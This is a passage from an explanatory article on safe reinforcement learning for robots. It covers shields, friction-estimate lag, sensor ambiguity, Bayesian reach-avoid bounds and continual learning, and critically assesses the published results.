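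and the same holds for the long-run average, with the average value of e. For δ = 2 per cent, the bound is 2 per cent if an acceptable action always exists, and 6.9 per cent if none exists in 5 per cent of steps. The theorem doesn't limit e, though. If e is 1, the bound is 100 per cent, which is true of any robot.

Even an average cost of 2 per cent allows 20 violations in a run of 1,000 steps. If violations occurred independently, nearly every run would contain at least one. If the robot instead broke the rule at every step of one run in fifty and never in the others, only 2 per cent of runs would contain any. The average cost is 2 per cent in both cases. A bound on the probability of any violation in a run is stronger, because if at most 2 per cent of runs contain one, the average cost can't exceed 2 per cent either.

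An average cost makes sense for a robot that may briefly enter a restricted area. It is much less suitable for the robot on the loading platform, which cannot recover from a fall.

The long-run average also does not reflect the 100 steps without a margin, because their share of an endless episode shrinks to zero. In a run of 1,000 steps, however, violations at all 100 would mean an average violation rate of 10 per cent.

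### What the shield achieved

The main tests used two simulated robots, a "point" robot and a car. Each had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding obstacles or staying inside a boundary. During training, Kwon and colleagues multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. They compared their method with six existing ones, all of which received the true parameters.

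One of the six, RCPO, subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. Kwon and colleagues added their safety term and shield to a version of RCPO that didn't receive the true parameters. The table gives results from the end of training, with 50 candidate actions per step:

| Task | Steps with a violation: RCPO | With safety term and shield | Return: RCPO | With safety term and shield |
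|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 2.34% | 16.35 | 14.37 |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.58% | 8.97 | 7.34 |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.53% | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 1.87% | 30.78 | 28.24 |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 2.65% | 15.64 | 13.23 |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.52% | 5.74 | 4.88 |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.50% | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.49% | 11.83 | 11.08 |

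Violations fell in seven of the eight tasks, but the return also fell in six. Most of the changes in the violation rate are smaller than the variation between the three training runs. With 10 candidates instead of 50, the violation rate fell in only four tasks. Kwon and colleagues call the improvement consistent, which seems too strong for these figures. Matching a method that was given the true parameters is still an achievement.

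The method helped most where the original controller was worst. When the team added it to another algorithm, PPO-Lag, violations by the point robot in the circle task fell from 13.4 to 2.4 per cent of steps. The safety term alone reduced them to 2.2 per cent, so the improvement was not due to the shield.

The tests on unseen physics used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and most tasks had two extra obstacles. Kwon and colleagues report that the combined method balanced return and violations well in all the tasks, while some existing methods stayed safe only by achieving little. They also tested the method on a running robot with 14 hidden parameters, including the lengths of its body parts, and found that it balanced return and violations better than RCPO did.

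The shield checked actions in 7 to 29 per cent of steps and increased the computation time per episode by 5 to 45 per cent. For the car in the goal task, the time rose from 3.9 to 5.1 seconds.

Knowing the parameters isn't enough to make a controller safe. In a separate comparison with the point robot, Kwon and colleagues varied the parameters between episodes and gave existing methods the true values. Total costs were more than twice as high as with constant physics, and the return fell from 25.9 to 16.5. Even with the correct values, a single policy still has to learn how to behave under all the different physical conditions.

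### When the estimate is out of date

Suppose the platform robot drives at 1 metre a second on dry concrete, where its tyres have a friction coefficient of 0.6, and then reaches ice, where the coefficient is 0.1. Its program averages the friction over the last 100 steps. The braking distance is speed² / (2 × friction × 9.81).

| Steps on ice | Estimated friction | Predicted braking distance | True braking distance |
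|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 8 cm | 51 cm |
| 20 | 0.50 | 10 cm | 51 cm |
| 50 | 0.35 | 15 cm | 51 cm |
| 90 | 0.15 | 34 cm | 51 cm |
| 100 | 0.10 | 51 cm | 51 cm |

After 50 steps, half the data come from the ice, but the predicted distance is still less than a third of the true one. Averaging over only 10 steps would shorten the delay but make random errors about three times as large. The table also understates the delay, because it assumes that every step reveals the friction. A robot rolling at a steady speed learns very little about its grip until it brakes.

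Drift causes a smaller error that never goes away. If friction falls by 0.001 per step, an average over 100 steps is about 50 steps behind, so the estimate stays about 0.05 too high.

The error margin offers some protection because bad predictions eventually widen it, but only after the errors have happened. If a program used the ordinary conformal rule and had stored 500 errors from dry concrete, the margin would equal the tenth-largest error, so it would take about ten bad predictions on ice to raise the margin to the size of the new errors. The adaptive version can react sooner, but it also needs at least one bad prediction.

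Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up over longer predictions. On ice, an action can look safe for the next two steps and still leave the robot unable to stop before it slides over the edge. Carr and colleagues' shield would block such an action, but it needs a complete model to do so.

### A heavy load or a faulty sensor

A model's prediction can differ from the sensor readings because either the model or the readings are wrong. Kwon and colleagues assume that the robot's state gives the true positions of nearby obstacles, so their program attributes every difference to the physics.

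Suppose a wheel sensor supplies both the robot's speed and the distance it has travelled. Each unit of push changes the true speed by b, and the sensor reports c times the true value. The reported change in speed is then

c × b × push

The readings depend only on the product of c and b. With a correct sensor (c = 1) and a load that halves the acceleration (b = 0.5), the product is 0.5. With a normal load (b = 1) and a sensor that reports half the true speed (c = 0.5), it is also 0.5. The two cases produce the same readings, so no amount of data from this sensor can distinguish them.

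The difference matters when the robot has to stop. Suppose the sensor reports 1 metre a second and the robot brakes with a push of −1. The heavy robot is travelling at 1 metre a second and stops within 1 metre, while the robot with the faulty sensor is travelling at 2 metres a second and needs 2 metres. A program that assumes a heavy load predicts 1 metre in both cases. The faulty sensor also halves the distance it reports, so the prediction appears correct and the error margin stays small.

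Assigning probabilities to a heavy load and a faulty sensor doesn't help tell them apart, because both explain every reading equally well. If a heavy load was nine times as likely as a faulty sensor before the run, it is still nine times as likely after a million readings. A betting monitor would raise the same alarm in both cases.

A second sensor of a different type, such as a range finder pointed at a fixed wall, can show whether the robot is approaching at 1 or 2 metres a second, unless that sensor is wrong too. Without a second sensor, the cautious choice is to allow 2 metres for stopping. Some faults are easier to recognise, such as a sensor that repeats the same number while the robot accelerates.

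### Learned physics with a guaranteed probability

In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) also learn the physics from data, but they calculate a lower bound on the probability that a robot reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Their model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights (its adjustable numbers) instead of one fixed value for each. Plausible weights give similar predictions where the robot has collected plenty of data, and more varied ones elsewhere.

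The program divides the state space into cells and works backwards from the goal, where the success probability is 1. For each other cell, it samples small ranges of weights and uses bounds like MOSAIC's to find those that send every state in the cell to places with a success probability of at least v. Then

lower bound = v × probability of those weights × probability that the noise stays within a limit

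If v is 0.8, the suitable weights have a total probability of 0.9, and the noise stays within its limit with probability 0.99, the bound is 0.71. The program counts all other weights and any noise above the limit as failures. It can also produce a new controller by trying 100 actions in each cell and keeping the one with the best bound.

The team tested this on a simulated puck that slides past obstacles to a goal. "Certified states" are those whose lower bound is above zero, however small.

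| Layout | Controller | Certified states | Average lower bound | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | Learned | 63.9% | 21.2% | 78.9% |
| One obstacle | New | 80.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Three obstacles | Learned | 48.4% | 19.2% | 80.5% |
| Three obstacles | New | 62.4% | 59.7% | 94% |
| Zigzag | Learned | 19.3% | 18.9% | 81.5% |
| Zigzag | New | 91.0% | 71.0% | 100% |

The proportion of certified states in the zigzag layout rose almost fivefold. Success in simulation rose far less, so a large part of the gain probably comes from choosing actions that are easier to verify.

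The bound applies to the learned model, and an overconfident model can produce a better bound. For the learned controller in the first layout, the average bound was 21.2 per cent with one method of estimating the weights and 39.9 per cent with another. Wicker and colleagues note that the second method tends to underestimate uncertainty.

The model also redraws the weights at every step, although the real physics doesn't change that way. The calculated risk can therefore be much too high or much too low, as with the TaxiNet model that redrew the lighting at each step.

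Friction and mass were the same in every run, so this method doesn't cover a robot that reaches ice. An engineer would have to collect new data, train the network again and repeat the proof. Training took about ten minutes, but certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, and computing a new controller took eight hours. Kwon and colleagues' program updates its estimate during the run, but its guarantee is much weaker.

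### Controllers that keep learning

If the changes are too large for a fixed policy, the robot may have to keep learning while it operates. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) with simulated walking robots that lost and regained legs every million steps while obeying a speed limit. They also used a robot arm that had to do a series of household tasks without tipping over a mug of coffee. The changes were abrupt, and the learning program was given the timing of each one.

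A learning controller can forget what it learned earlier. The team's method, Safe EWC, discourages changes to weights that mattered in previous tasks and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table compares it with PPO, which ignores safety, and CPO, which limits each policy update to keep the expected cost within bounds. Higher forgetting scores are worse.

| Method | Two-legged runner: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: tasks completed | Cost |
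|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Safe EWC did well with the runner, but with the arm it protected the mug mostly because it failed to do the tasks. The arm's costs also varied enormously between training runs.

With every method, the walking robots broke the speed limit more often just after each change, although the limit stayed the same. With CPO, the arm tipped the mug more often when it switched from the tap to the button, and again when it later returned to the button. Coursey and colleagues leave gradual changes and unreliable detection of changes to future work. A real robot usually gets no notice of a change, so its extra risk would begin before the learning program started to adapt.

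*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a program that forecasts future conditions and restricts the controller in advance if it may not adapt quickly enough. In a simulated motorway-merging task, this led to fewer violations than fixed restrictions, but Tomashevskiy claims this only when the conditions are estimated well. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) goes further by treating a region as unsafe if the controller couldn't adapt to it in time, even when the region isn't dangerous in itself.

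By this reasoning, if the robot that averages friction over 100 steps can tolerate an error of 0.05 and its estimate is 50 steps behind, it can cope with friction that falls by up to 0.001 per step. If the program forecasts a faster fall, the robot should slow down beforehand. This could work for tyre wear or approaching rain, but the program cannot forecast a patch of ice unless a sensor detects the ice before the wheels reach it.
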